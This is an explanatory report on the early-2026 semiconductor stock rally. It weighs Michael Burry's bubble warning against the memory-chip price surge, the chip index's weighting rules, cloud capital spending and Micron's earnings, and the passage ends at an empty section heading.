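# The semiconductor stock rally of early 2026 and Michael Burry's bubble warning

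## Burry's warning and the rise it pointed to

Chip company shares rose by about two thirds between the end of 2025 and 8 May 2026. The usual measure of these shares is the PHLX Semiconductor Index (SOX), a weighted index of 30 US-listed chip companies, called "the chip index" below. Demand for artificial intelligence hardware had outgrown the supply of memory chips, and profits were climbing, but investors disagreed about how much of the rise those profits could justify. The chip index had more than doubled by the end of June but later lost much of that gain. In early December it fell 6.4 percent in one day (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026).

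A rise like this can have several causes at once. Companies may earn more, investors may pay more for the same earnings, and some people buy a stock because its price has been rising, which traders call momentum buying. In May, the investor Michael Burry thought momentum buying had become the main cause.

### The post of 8 May

Burry is a hedge fund investor who made his fortune by predicting the collapse of the US subprime mortgage market, which set off the financial crisis of 2008. Michael Lewis told the story in *The Big Short*, which later became a film.

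On Friday 8 May 2026 Burry wrote on the newsletter platform Substack that jobs and consumer sentiment had stopped explaining share prices. Stocks, he wrote, "are going straight up because they have been going straight up". AI was the idea behind the rise, and Burry doubted that investors understood it as well as they thought. The rise felt to him like "the last months of the 1999-2000 bubble", the boom in internet and technology shares that ended in March 2000. The Miami Herald's *Michael Burry has a blunt message on the stock market for 2026* (2026) is the source of these quotations. Index.vn's *Michael Burry warns AI-driven stock rally resembles late 1990s dot-com bubble* (2026) marks gaps between the sentences, so the widely circulated passage is a set of extracts. Burry also complained that he had heard nothing but AI on the radio during a long drive. The Miami Herald and Briefs' *Michael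 Burry Says The AI Rally Is Starting To Look Like 1999* (2026) give different wordings of that remark, so only its gist is reliable.

Burry compared the chip index's rise to that of 1999-2000, using charts of the run-up to March 2000. The figures reported alongside his comparison came from CNBC, which said, in a report many other outlets repeated, that the index was up about 65 percent for the year and more than 10 percent that week.

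Trading on 8 May partly fitted Burry's view that stocks had stopped reacting to economic news, though one day is weak evidence either way. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, closed at a record 7,398 even though the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment fell to a record low. But the stock record came after a better-than-expected jobs report. *‘The Big Short’ Burry says the market feels like the final stage* (Financial News, 2026) suggests that investors were giving the jobs figures more weight than the sentiment survey, which would be an ordinary reaction to economic news.

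Most reports mention Burry alongside Paul Tudor Jones, an investor famous for predicting the crash of October 1987. Jones also saw similarities to 1999, but expected the rise to last another year or two. Burry had reportedly bet on a fall by buying put options on SOXX, a chip fund. These options gain value when the fund's price falls.

The Miami Herald called Burry's record since 2008 mixed, judging him good at diagnosis but early on timing. Two days after the warning, Burry answered his critics in *Short Thoughts May 10, 2026* (Burry, 2026). He listed the calls he believes he got right, including 2000, 2007 and the meme-stock crash of 2021, and said most of the "crash calls" others credit to him came from reporters misreading regulatory filings. He added that he had owned mostly ordinary shares for nearly his whole career, and that this time he really was giving a warning. His own list of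 successes is weak evidence, so his claim about chip stocks has to be judged on the numbers.

### What the chip index contains

Nasdaq, the exchange company that runs the chip index, chooses the index's members once a year under the rules in its *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index* (2026). The 30 largest eligible companies by market value on the last trading day of July make up the index from September. A company can be based anywhere, but it must trade on a US exchange and be classed under semiconductors or production equipment. The index therefore includes toolmakers such as Applied Materials and the Dutch firm ASML as well as chip designers such as Nvidia.

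Nasdaq weights the companies in the index by market value, then caps the weights. The largest company may make up at most 12 percent of the index, the second largest 10, the third 8 and any other company 4. Nasdaq spreads the excess over the smaller members until every weight is within its limit. According to Nasdaq's *The PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index (SOX) Consultation* (2024), these caps replaced a limit of 8 percent for each of five companies because most respondents wanted the change, and some thought it would better reflect the state of the industry. Foreign companies can weigh less than their size suggests, because Nasdaq counts only the shares that a US bank holds on deposit for American trading. For example, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing (TSMC), which makes chips for much of the industry, made up only about 3 percent of the index in the spring of 2026.

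Nasdaq applies the caps only at its quarterly rebalancing, so stocks that outperform the index gain weight until the next one. In 2026 the spring rebalancing took effect on 23 March, and the next was due on 22 June. Stock Analysis' *Invesco PHLX Semiconductor ETF (SOXQ)* (2026) lists the weights on 24 April in a fund that tracks the chip index. The caps let only three companies exceed 4 percent at a rebalancing, but by that date six were above 5 percent (Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Marvell, Intel and AMD). Micron, the American memory maker, had 7.39 percent. By 31 May, according to Equibles' *SOXQ · Invesco PHLX Semiconductor ETF ETF* (2026), it had 11.76 percent and was the largest holding, ahead of Nvidia. A stock that starts at 4 percent and triples before the next rebalancing adds 8 percentage points to the index's return by itself.

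Sandisk, whose shares rose even more than most, was not in the index, so none of the 65 percent came directly from its shares. The Invesco fund's complete list for 31 May has 30 companies, and Sandisk is not among them. The reason may be timing. Nasdaq had chosen the members using values from the end of July 2025, and Sandisk outgrew the small-company class only that autumn, when its shares gained nearly 400 percent in three months, as Invezz reported in *SanDisk to join the S&P 500 as Strategy misses out again* (2025). Its industry class may also have ruled it out. On 20 April 2026, Sandisk joined a different index, the Nasdaq-100, which consists of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange (Nasdaq, 2026).

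SOXX, the fund on which Burry bought puts, does not track the chip index either. It is the iShares Semiconductor ETF (an ETF is a fund that investors can trade like a share), and iShares (2026) gives its benchmark as the NYSE Semiconductor Index, which has a different compiler and different weights. Equibles' *SOXX · iShares Semiconductor ETF ETF* (2026) shows 30 stocks in SOXX at the end of June, 27 of which were also in the Invesco fund a month earlier. The other three were the Asian firms ASE and United Microelectronics and the European firm STMicroelectronics; the chip index instead had Coherent, GlobalFoundries and Qorvo. Sandisk was in neither. The weights still make a difference. By 4 September, SOXX was up about 73 percent for the year and the Invesco fund 66.

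### When the gain came

The chip index closed 2025 at 7,083.13, excluding dividends (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*, 2026). By 8 May, it had risen 66.2 percent since the start of the year, according to the newsletter *Red Hot SOX* (thruthecycle, 2026), slightly more than the rounded 65 percent in news reports. That implies a close between 11,769 and 11,776. The same newsletter puts the twelve-month rise at 163.6 percent, so the index had already gained nearly 60 percent between May and December 2025.

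Most of the 2026 gain came well after the start of the year. The level on 31 March shows this, and two later facts are enough to establish the timing.

Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026) reported that the chip index rose 87.8 percent in the second quarter and had more than doubled in 2026 by 30 June. The index was therefore above 14,166, twice its year-end level, on 30 June and above 7,543 (14,166 ÷ 1.878) on 31 March.

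The Invesco fund supplies a ceiling. On 4 September it cost $92.40 and was up 65.99 percent for the year, so it had started the year at about $55.70. Its highest price in the twelve months to that date was $115.34, about 107 percent above the start. If the index was never more than about 107 percent up, it stood no higher than roughly 14,680 on 30 June, and so no higher than about 7,820 on 31 March. (Dividends and fees blur this a little, but not by enough to matter.)

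| Date | Chip index | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2025 | 7,083.13 | Closing value |
| 31 March 2026 | 7,540 to 7,820 | Second-quarter rise and the fund's highest price |
| 8 May 2026 | about 11,775 | Rise of 66.2 percent for the year |

The chip index gained between 6 and 10 percent in the first three months of the year and between 51 and 56 percent in the next 38 days. By 8 May it had added roughly 4,690 points, 84 to 90 percent of them after 31 March. It rose more than 10 percent in the final week alone, which accounted for over a fifth of that total.

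The rise looks even steeper when counted from one day earlier. A version of the index that gives every company the same weight rose 6.5 percent on 31 March, from 1,335.40 to 1,422.19, according to FRED's *PHLX Semiconductor Equal Weighted Net Total Return Index (NASDAQESOXNR)* (2026). If the chip index moved about as much, it had closed on 30 March somewhere between 7,080 and 7,340. Index.vn's *Michael Burry warns AI-driven tech rally may be unsustainable and urges de-risking* reports a rise of nearly 70 percent from late March to 11 May, which suggests a close near the bottom of that range. VanEck's SMH, a different chip fund, also had its low for the period on 30 March, according to ConvexTrade's *Semiconductors (SMH) in 2026* (2026). It had gained 8 percent in January and then lost most of that in March. By the close on 30 March, then, chip stocks had gained little or nothing for the year,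 and nearly all of the rise that alarmed Burry took less than six weeks.

Those weeks included a ceasefire in the war with Iran and a record 17 straight days of gains, which carried the index past 10,000 on 23 April. Buyers chasing a rising price would produce a rise this fast, but so could a cluster of good news about profits, because companies report first-quarter results and analysts redo their forecasts in April and early May. On 23 April, Texas Instruments rose more than 15 percent after its results, according to gmt8press' *US Stock Market Move*.

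### Earnings, and the price of earnings

The news about profits was mostly about memory. DRAM is a computer's working memory, which loses its data when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips placed beside an AI processor so that data reaches it quickly. NAND is the storage memory in solid-state drives, and it keeps data without power. Large buyers and memory makers agree on a contract price, usually for a quarter, while the spot price is what a buyer pays for immediate delivery. Spot prices can change daily, but contract prices change only when the parties next negotiate, so a jump in spot prices may take months to reach a memory maker's accounts. Supply responds slowly because, as Axios notes, new factories are expensive and take a long time to build, so a jump in demand raises prices more than it raises supply.

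To separate higher profits from higher prices for the same profits, one line of arithmetic is enough:

**share price = expected earnings per share × forward P/E**

Expected earnings here are the profits per share that analysts forecast for the next twelve months. The forward P/E (price-to-earnings ratio) is the share price divided by that forecast, so the equation is true by definition. Fund companies often publish a P/E based on the past twelve months' profits instead, which is much higher when profits are growing fast. SOXX's fact sheet for 30 June gave a backward-looking P/E of 76.39 (iShares, 2026). That figure seems inconsistent with the sheet's glossary, which caps each holding's ratio at 60.

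A hypothetical company's shares cost $100 and its expected earnings are $5 a share, so its forward P/E is 20. Its shares then rise 65 percent.

| | Expected earnings per share | Forward P/E | Share price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | $5.00 | 20 | $100 |
| Only expected earnings rise | $8.25 | 20 | $165 |
| Only the forward P/E rises | $5.00 | 33 | $165 |
| Expected earnings double, forward P/E falls | $10.00 | 16.5 | $165 |

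The share price alone does not show which of these cases applies. Momentum buying pushes up the forward P/E, since buying a stock only because its price rose does not change the company's profits. But the forward P/E can also rise for sound reasons, such as good prospects beyond the next twelve months or lower interest rates. A falling ratio does not rule out a bubble either. If investors suspect that profits are near a peak, they should pay a lower multiple of them, and momentum may keep the multiple from falling as far as it should.

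The forecast can also be wrong, and in the memory business a small error in the chip price can cause a much larger error in earnings. Suppose the invented company sells ten memory chips a year for each of its shares, at $1.50 apiece, and each chip costs $1 to make. Ignoring tax and other costs, it earns $5 a share. If the chip price rises 22 percent, to $1.825, and costs stay the same, earnings rise 65 percent, to $8.25 a share. Gross margin, the portion of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, rises from 33 to 45 percent.

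Three days before his warning, Burry (2026) wrote in *Trading Post Tuesday May 5, 2026* that the Nasdaq-100 had reached a record 6.73 times its companies' sales. In the example, the price-to-sales ratio rises from 6.7 to 9.0 while the forward P/E stays at 20, because more of each dollar of sales is now profit. A record price-to-sales ratio can therefore mean that investors have become careless or that margins have risen. If margins have risen, the concern is whether they will last.

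Investors were already arguing about that in February, over Sandisk. Sanyal (2026), in *SanDisk Isn't Nvidia*, described an attack on the stock by Citron Research, a firm that profits when the shares it criticises fall. Citron complained that the market priced Sandisk like Nvidia although Sandisk "sells a commodity", and Sanyal added that NAND has always been prone to gluts. Gluts happen partly because companies order factories while prices are high, and the extra chips arrive years later, whether or not buyers still want them. If the invented company's chips then fall back to $1.50, its earnings fall back to $5, and an investor who paid $165, believing this was 20 times earnings, has paid 33 times.

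## The memory-chip shortage and the jump in prices

In the invented example above, a 22 percent rise in chip prices increased the company's earnings by 65 percent. Actual memory prices rose much faster. The contract price of conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM, roughly doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce expected it to rise by more than another 50 percent in the second quarter.

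### Why supply could not keep up

An AI server needs HBM for its AI processors, conventional DRAM for its CPUs and NAND for storage. In early 2026 the cloud companies wanted more of all three. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) attributes this partly to inference, the work of running finished AI models for users. As inference grew, cloud companies bought more general-purpose servers, which use conventional DRAM modules in many sizes, so they were now competing with PC makers for much the same chips.

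Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earned about 90 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the first quarter, according to TrendForce. All three had been moving capacity to HBM, which left fewer production lines for laptop memory. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this switch as the main cause of the shortage. The switch also reduces ordinary memory output by more than it increases HBM output, according to Newswav's *AI boom is reshaping the global memory industry*.

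The big price rises were in ordinary memory, not HBM. TrendForce found that HBM contract prices fell in 2026, and that this held back SK Hynix, which sells proportionally more HBM than its two rivals. SK Hynix's DRAM revenue grew 62.5 percent in the first quarter, against 93.4 percent at Samsung.

NAND also became scarce, partly because some manufacturers make both NAND and DRAM. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) reported that manufacturers were converting some NAND lines to DRAM because they expected DRAM to be more profitable, even though NAND orders already far exceeded what the factories could produce.

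A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* says manufacturers also still fear building too much. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* reports that during the last glut, in early 2023, the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock. For 2026, TrendForce expected manufacturers to increase output mainly by upgrading existing lines to fit more memory on each silicon wafer.

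DRAM makers had almost run out of inventory by 5 January, according to TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications* (2026), so inventories could not fill the gap either. The same release says NAND makers were controlling shipments to protect profits, so some of the shortage was deliberate. That part could end sooner than the part that depends on new factories.

When supply is nearly fixed, or "inelastic", a rise in demand can push prices up sharply. Suppose memory makers sell 100 chips a quarter at $10 each. Data centres then want 20 more, whatever the price, but the memory makers can produce only 2 more, so phone and PC makers have to give up the other 18. If phone and PC makers buy 2 fewer chips for every dollar added to the price, the price must rise by $9, to $19. Output has then grown by 2 percent and the price by 90 percent. If the memory makers could have produced all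 20 extra chips at the same price, it would have stayed at $10.

Cloud companies accepted higher memory prices, and other customers followed to avoid losing their allocations. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) reports that PC makers paid more even as the outlook for PC demand worsened, because memory makers had cut shipments to them.

### How much prices rose

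TrendForce attributes its price figures to a "memory pricing survey". Its public releases give percentage ranges and the reasons for them, but not whom it surveys or how it averages the answers. Its more detailed reports are for paying members. The figures are widely quoted, and reports that quote them often mix forecasts with prices that buyers and sellers had already agreed on.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND | Status |
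| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | | Settled |
| Q1 2026, as of 5 January | +55–60% | +33–38% | Forecast |
| Q1 2026, as of 2 February | +90–95% | +55–60% | Forecast |
| Q1 2026, as of 1 June | +93–98% | | Settled |
| Q2 2026, as of 31 March | +58–63% | +70–75% | Forecast |

The rise of 90 to 95 percent that many reports give for the first quarter is the February forecast, and the settled figure was slightly higher. For NAND, Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* gives a first-quarter rise of about 60 percent, which is the top of the February range and may just repeat that forecast. The fourth-quarter figure also comes from TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq (2026).

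Compounded, the settled first-quarter rise and the forecast second-quarter rise would bring conventional DRAM to 3.0 to 3.2 times its price in late 2025 (1.93 × 1.58 to 1.98 × 1.63) and NAND to 2.7 to 2.8 times (1.60 × 1.70 to 1.60 × 1.75). If the rise at the end of 2025 is included, conventional DRAM would cost 4.4 to 4.8 times its price in the third quarter of that year.

In the second quarter, Samsung's average price rose by a mid-40s percentage for DRAM and a high-60s percentage for NAND, according to AlphaSense's *Samsung Electronics Co Ltd Earnings*. The NAND increase was close to the forecast, but the DRAM increase was well below it. Samsung's DRAM average includes HBM, so the forecast for conventional DRAM could still have been right. Even if conventional DRAM rose only as fast as Samsung's average, it cost about 2.8 times as much in the second quarter as in late 2025.

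By 2 February, TrendForce had already predicted record price rises, but the chip index gained no more than about 10 percent in the whole first quarter. The doubling of DRAM prices alone therefore doesn't explain why chip shares took off in April. By then, TrendForce had added a forecast of another large rise on top of the doubling, and companies were about to publish the first accounts that included the doubled prices.

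The January forecast for DRAM was also 38 percentage points too low. An analyst who had based earnings estimates on it would have had to raise them a lot by April, even if their view of AI had not changed.

### What the cloud companies planned to spend

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta reported results on 29 April and updated their plans for capital spending (long-lived assets such as buildings and servers). Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion in calendar 2026, including $40 billion in the quarter to June, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its range for the year by $5 billion, to between $180 billion and $190 billion, and expected a significant further increase in 2027. Meta (2026) raised its range by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion, some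 of it on warehouses and robots.

Together the four companies planned to spend roughly $700 billion. Alphabet and Meta each planned to spend about twice as much as in 2025, when Alphabet spent $91.4 billion (RBN Energy, *Q1 2026 Earnings Calls*, 2026) and Meta spent $72.2 billion (Gerut, 2026).

The shortage caused some of the increase. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its $190 billion budget to higher component prices. Meta gave component prices as the main reason for raising its range, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, singled out "particularly memory pricing", as MarketBeat reported. An investor who counted higher memory prices and Meta's bigger budget as separate pieces of good news for chip companies was largely counting the same thing twice. The budgets do show that these customers would rather pay more than go without, which was the assumption about data centres in the example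 above.

Most of the money was also still unspent. Meta's capital spending in the first quarter was $19.84 billion, and it would have to average about $35 billion over each of the next three quarters to reach the bottom of its new range. Alphabet spent $35.7 billion and would need about $48 billion a quarter. S&P Global (2026) noted that Alphabet's first-quarter spending was slightly below analysts' expectations, mainly because of the timing of chip deployments and data centre construction. Delays like these mattered later, when memory arrived before the servers were ready.

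### Who gained and who paid

SK Hynix made an operating profit of 37.6 trillion won ($25.4 billion) in the first quarter, five times as much as a year earlier, on revenue of 52.6 trillion won, according to Park's *SK hynix posts fivefold profit surge in Q1, beats estimates*. Its operating margin was 72 percent, up from 58 percent in the previous quarter, when it earned 19.2 trillion won on revenue of 32.8 trillion, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker smashes Q1 records, upbeat on memory upcycle outlook*. Revenue therefore grew by 19.8 trillion won and operating profit by 18.4 trillion, or 93 percent of the added revenue. The growth came mostly from higher chip prices, since making many more chips would have added to the company's costs.

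Samsung (2026) reported similar results on 30 April. Its chip division made an operating profit of 53.7 trillion won on revenue of 81.7 trillion, a margin of 66 percent. That was 94 percent of the company's operating profit. The division's revenue rose 86 percent from the previous quarter. Samsung cited limited supply and higher prices across the industry, and demand for its AI products.

Neither company was in the chip index, because neither had a US listing when Nasdaq chose the members. Their results show that memory profits had risen very sharply before Burry wrote his post, but not how much of the rise surprised investors. SK Hynix's profit increased fivefold, yet it was only about 3 percent above the 36.4 trillion won that analysts had expected.

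The jump in memory prices raised costs for phone and PC makers. DRAM can account for up to 30 percent of the cost of making a phone or laptop, according to CSIS. Going into 2026, Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15 to 20 percent. In June, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the situation "unsustainable" when explaining the company's own price increases. TrendForce found that the memory in some cheap electronics had come to cost more than the finished product sold for.

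Phone memory prices kept rising in the spring. In mid-May, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26* (2026) put the second-quarter increase at 70 to 83 percent, depending on the type of memory. Phone makers were cutting production and putting less memory in each model, with mid-range phones going back to 8 gigabytes. Phone shipments had already fallen 4.1 percent in the first quarter from a year earlier, according to the research firm IDC.

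Samsung sells memory chips but also needs them for its phones, so higher prices both helped and hurt it. TechSpot's *Samsung is locking in five-year chip deals* (2026) reported that its phone division lost 700 billion won in the second quarter, the division's first quarterly loss. Such losses are a side effect of the boom, but they also point to a weakness in it, because memory makers depend more on a few cloud companies as phone and PC makers buy less.

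### Long-term agreements

A long-term agreement is a supply contract that lasts longer than the usual quarter and fixes volumes, and sometimes prices or prepayments. These agreements vary widely in strength. In January 2026, cloud companies and server makers were still negotiating one-year agreements, according to TrendForce. By October, AI and cloud companies were increasingly signing for three to five years, and such contracts covered up to 70 percent of the big memory makers' capacity, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026).

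The terms determine who loses money if the market turns. A minimum price, or floor, protects the memory maker, and a maximum, or cap, protects the customer. With a floor of $12 and a cap of $20, the makers in the example above would get $12 a chip if the market price dropped to $9, but only $20 if it rose to $30. A customer that has prepaid could lose that money if it backs out. Under a take-or-pay clause, the customer pays for the agreed amount even if it doesn't collect the chips. Micron introduced agreements of this kind, and *Micron's memory boom* (Vellante, 2026) describes them as a change in how customers and suppliers share risk.

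On 30 July, Samsung said it had signed supply contracts with five of the largest data centre operators and was close to signing with five more. The contracts run for at least five years, include upfront payments and floor prices, and will cover 60 to 70 percent of its future capacity, according to TechSpot.

TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), published on 9 July, gives the caps in these agreements as one reason to expect slower price rises from the third quarter, because suppliers could no longer raise prices freely for several US cloud companies.

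A long-term agreement reduces shareholders' profit in a shortage but partly protects them in a glut. If the protection holds, it would justify a higher forward P/E for memory companies than they had in past booms.

### Did customers order more than they needed?

Shortages tend to exaggerate demand. A customer that needs 100 chips but expects to receive only 70 percent of its order has a reason to order 143, and one that expects prices to double next quarter has a reason to buy next quarter's chips now. Padded orders disappear once supply improves. Early purchases are real sales, but they reduce later ones. Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, argues more generally that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment.

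In the example above, suppose data centres use only 10 of their 20 extra chips each quarter and store the rest. While they do this, the price is $19. When they stop adding to the stock, it falls to $14. If they then use up the stock and buy no extra chips for a quarter, the price falls to $9, below its level before the boom, even though actual use of memory hasn't changed.

The usual reply is that customers who sign multi-year contracts and pay in advance must intend to buy the chips they ordered. Readers can compare both positions with what happened to inventories and contracts in 2026.

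Some buyers were certainly stockpiling. TrendForce reported in January that cloud companies were bringing orders forward, and wrote in February that buyers of solid-state drives for data centres "actively stockpile inventory". It also said that DRAM suppliers were allocating output based on their own assessments of customers' actual demand, which suggests that they did not trust the orders. CIGI mentions reports of hoarding by both small traders and major manufacturers.

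By summer some of the stockpiles were visible. PC makers had stocked up on solid-state drives "aggressively" in the first half of the year and then resisted paying more, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). In the third quarter buyers of phone memory held an average of 12 to 14 weeks of inventory and had become less eager to agree on prices, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*.

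The evidence is harder to interpret for the cloud companies, which matter most. TrendForce reported on 9 July that DRAM had piled up at US cloud companies during the second quarter because a shortage of CPUs had slowed server assembly. The companies kept buying anyway because they expected memory to be scarce in 2027. TrendForce's early estimate was that the supply of server memory modules would grow by only 15 to 20 percent that year, much less than shipments of server CPUs.

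If that estimate is right, the cloud companies bought DRAM early and will use it, but some of what they bought in the spring, when chip shares were rising fastest, went into storage. No one seems to have published how much.

Low inventories at the memory makers are weaker evidence against over-ordering than they seem, because they fall whether customers install the chips or store them. TrendForce described these inventories as "extremely low" in the second quarter, far below the 31 weeks of early 2023. The spot market provides somewhat better evidence. In May, buyers were raising their bids for current-generation DRAM (DDR5) because they needed stock for urgent orders, according to Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update*, which carried TrendForce's report. At least some customers were short of chips at the time, although demand for the older DDR4 was sluggish.

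At the end of 2025, phone makers signed long-term agreements or looser memoranda to buy memory chips. By mid-May, TrendForce thought they might struggle to buy the agreed volumes, so a long-term agreement alone doesn't guarantee a sale.

Samsung's later contracts with data centre operators look much firmer, given the floors and upfront payments. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals* that Samsung's advances from customers rose 70.4 percent in the first half of 2026. That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't measure memory prepayments alone, but it fits Samsung's account.

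If the cloud companies have overestimated how much memory they need, take-or-pay clauses and prepayments will shift much of the loss from the memory makers to them, but won't prevent it. Samsung would still have to sell the 30 to 40 percent of its capacity outside the contracts at market prices, and customers with too much memory would have little reason to buy any of it. The contracts also protect the memory makers only if a handful of customers can and will keep paying for five years.

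The over-ordering argument therefore seems right about part of the demand in the spring, and the reply about much of the revenue that memory makers have since secured. On 8 May, investors could see the first-quarter profits, the forecast of further price rises and TrendForce's remarks about stockpiling, but Samsung did not describe its floor prices and upfront payments until almost twelve weeks later.

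## Micron

Three companies make most of the world's DRAM, and Micron was the only one in the chip index. Its fiscal year ends around the start of September, so its second quarter closed on 26 February and investors saw its accounts six weeks before Samsung's.

On 18 March, Micron (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $23.86 billion, against $8.05 billion a year earlier. Adjusted earnings, which leave out share-based pay and some one-off items, were $12.20 a share, up from $1.56. The adjusted gross margin was 74.9 percent, a company record, up from 37.9 percent.

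For the next quarter, Micron forecast revenue of about $33.5 billion, a gross margin of about 81 percent and adjusted earnings of about $19.15 a share. That quarterly revenue would exceed the company's revenue for any full year through fiscal 2024.

Analysts had expected far less. A week later, S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts had raised their forecasts of Micron's DRAM revenue for that quarter by 41 percent. If the new forecasts matched Micron's guidance and DRAM stayed at 79 percent of revenue, the old forecasts were about $19 billion. That was close to the $18.8 billion in DRAM revenue Micron had just reported, so analysts had apparently expected the jump in prices to stop.

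### How higher prices became profit

Micron sold only slightly more memory than in the previous quarter. In Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), finance chief Mark Murphy said DRAM prices had risen by a percentage in the mid-60s and shipments by one in the mid-single digits. NAND prices had risen by a percentage in the high 70s, while NAND shipments had grown even less than DRAM shipments. Both price increases partly reflect a shift toward more expensive products.

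The unadjusted accounts for the two quarters show what this did to profit:

| | Quarter to 27 November 2025 | Quarter to 26 February 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $13.64 billion | $23.86 billion | +75% |
| Cost of goods sold | $6.00 billion | $6.11 billion | +2% |
| Gross profit | $7.65 billion | $17.76 billion | +132% |
| Operating profit | $6.14 billion | $16.14 billion | +163% |

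Revenue rose by $10.2 billion and the cost of making the chips by $0.1 billion, so about 99 cents of each extra dollar became gross profit.

When costs stay fixed, there is a simple rule for how much profit grows:

**growth in gross profit = growth in revenue ÷ gross margin before the rise**

Micron's unadjusted gross margin had been 56 percent, so the rule gives 75 ÷ 0.56, or 134 percent. The actual figure was 132 percent.

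The rule also means that the effect weakens as margins rise. At the 38 percent margin of early 2025, a 10 percent price rise would have increased Micron's gross profit by about 26 percent. At an 85 percent margin, the same rise increases it by only about 12 percent. By the spring of 2026 most of the effect was gone, so Micron's profits could keep growing quickly only if memory prices did too.

Higher prices alone raised profit most clearly in the Micron unit that sells memory for phones and PCs. The unit's revenue rose 81 percent in the quarter although it shipped less memory, and its gross margin rose from 54 to 79 percent, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. The margin later reached 88 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Customers had little choice but to pay, since Micron said in March that it could meet only half to two thirds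 of demand in the medium term, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

### A rally between two reports

Chip stocks as a group fell in March and hit their low on the 30th, twelve days after Micron's report, so the report did not start the rally. Micron's shares had already soared by the time it next published quarterly results, on 24 June.

Micron's shares gained about 41 percent in the first 20 days of April, according to Miami Herald's *Micron sits at the center of a red-hot chip rally* (2026). Micron's weight in the Invesco fund rose from 7.39 percent on 24 April to 11.76 percent on 31 May, with no rebalancing in between, so Micron outperformed the fund by about 59 percent (11.76 ÷ 7.39). Together, these figures imply that the shares more than doubled between the end of March and the end of May, unless chip stocks as a whole lost more than a fifth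 of their value in the last three weeks of May.

Investors did get news about memory in those weeks, from other companies and from forecasters:

- On 31 March, two weeks after Micron issued its guidance, TrendForce forecast another large rise in contract prices.
- In April, TSMC raised its revenue forecast for the year, and ASML raised its outlook for 2026.
- The research firm Gartner forecast that the world's memory revenue would triple in 2026, to $633.3 billion. It also warned that high memory prices could delay demand outside AI into 2028.
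- At the end of April, the big cloud companies updated their spending plans and Samsung published its results.

The ceasefire with Iran also came in this period, but had little to do with what Micron would earn.

Much of this news was a good reason to expect more profit from Micron, and the company's own forecast was too low. Revenue for the quarter to 28 May was $41.46 billion, 24 percent above the guidance Micron had given ten weeks before the quarter ended, and earnings per share were 31 percent above guidance. The lack of new financial results from Micron therefore does not show that buyers were ignoring profits. It is harder to establish whether expected profits rose as much as the share price did.

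### Splitting the gain

On 25 March, analysts expected Micron to earn about $58 a share in fiscal 2026, according to S&P Global. Micron had already earned $16.98 of that in the first half of the year, which left about $41 for the second half, from March to August.

Just before the June results, analysts expected third-quarter earnings of $20.86 a share and fourth-quarter revenue of $43.6 billion, according to *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026). With a gross margin of about 84 percent, that revenue would produce earnings of roughly $26 a share. The half-year forecast had therefore risen from $41 to about $47 a share, but Micron actually earned $58.53.

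The table divides an assumed doubling of the share price, which is probably a little less than the actual rise, by the growth in expected earnings.

| Earnings per share, March to August | Compared with the March forecast | Rise in the multiple if the shares doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast just before the June results: about $47 | +14% | 75% |
| Actual: $58.53 | +43% | 40% |

Based on the published forecasts, most of the doubling came from investors paying more for the same expected earnings. But those forecasts were too low, and some buyers probably realised it, since TrendForce's price figures were public. Even if buyers foresaw both quarters perfectly (second row), the multiple they paid rose by 40 percent, which accounts for about half of the doubling.

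This probably overstates the role of the multiple somewhat, because a proper forward P/E covers twelve months, and expectations for fiscal 2027 may have risen faster than those for the summer. The higher multiple also doesn't prove momentum buying, since buyers may have come to expect a longer shortage. But a large part of the April and May gain came from something other than the next two quarters' profits, which is at least consistent with Burry's complaint.

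The pattern reversed in late June. After Micron reported its results, Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore raised his forecast of the company's fiscal 2027 earnings by 40 percent, to $168 a share. The shares, which had closed at $1,048.51 shortly before the results, rose 16 percent on them, according to Axios. Based on Moore's forecasts, the price-to-earnings ratio fell from nearly 9 to about 7.

Profits also outgrew the share price over the whole year to June. The shares rose 836.5 percent over twelve months, according to Axios, while quarterly earnings rose 1,215 percent, from $1.91 to $25.11 a share. Relative to profits, the stock became more expensive in April and May but cheaper over the full year.

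### Why a low P/E can be a warning

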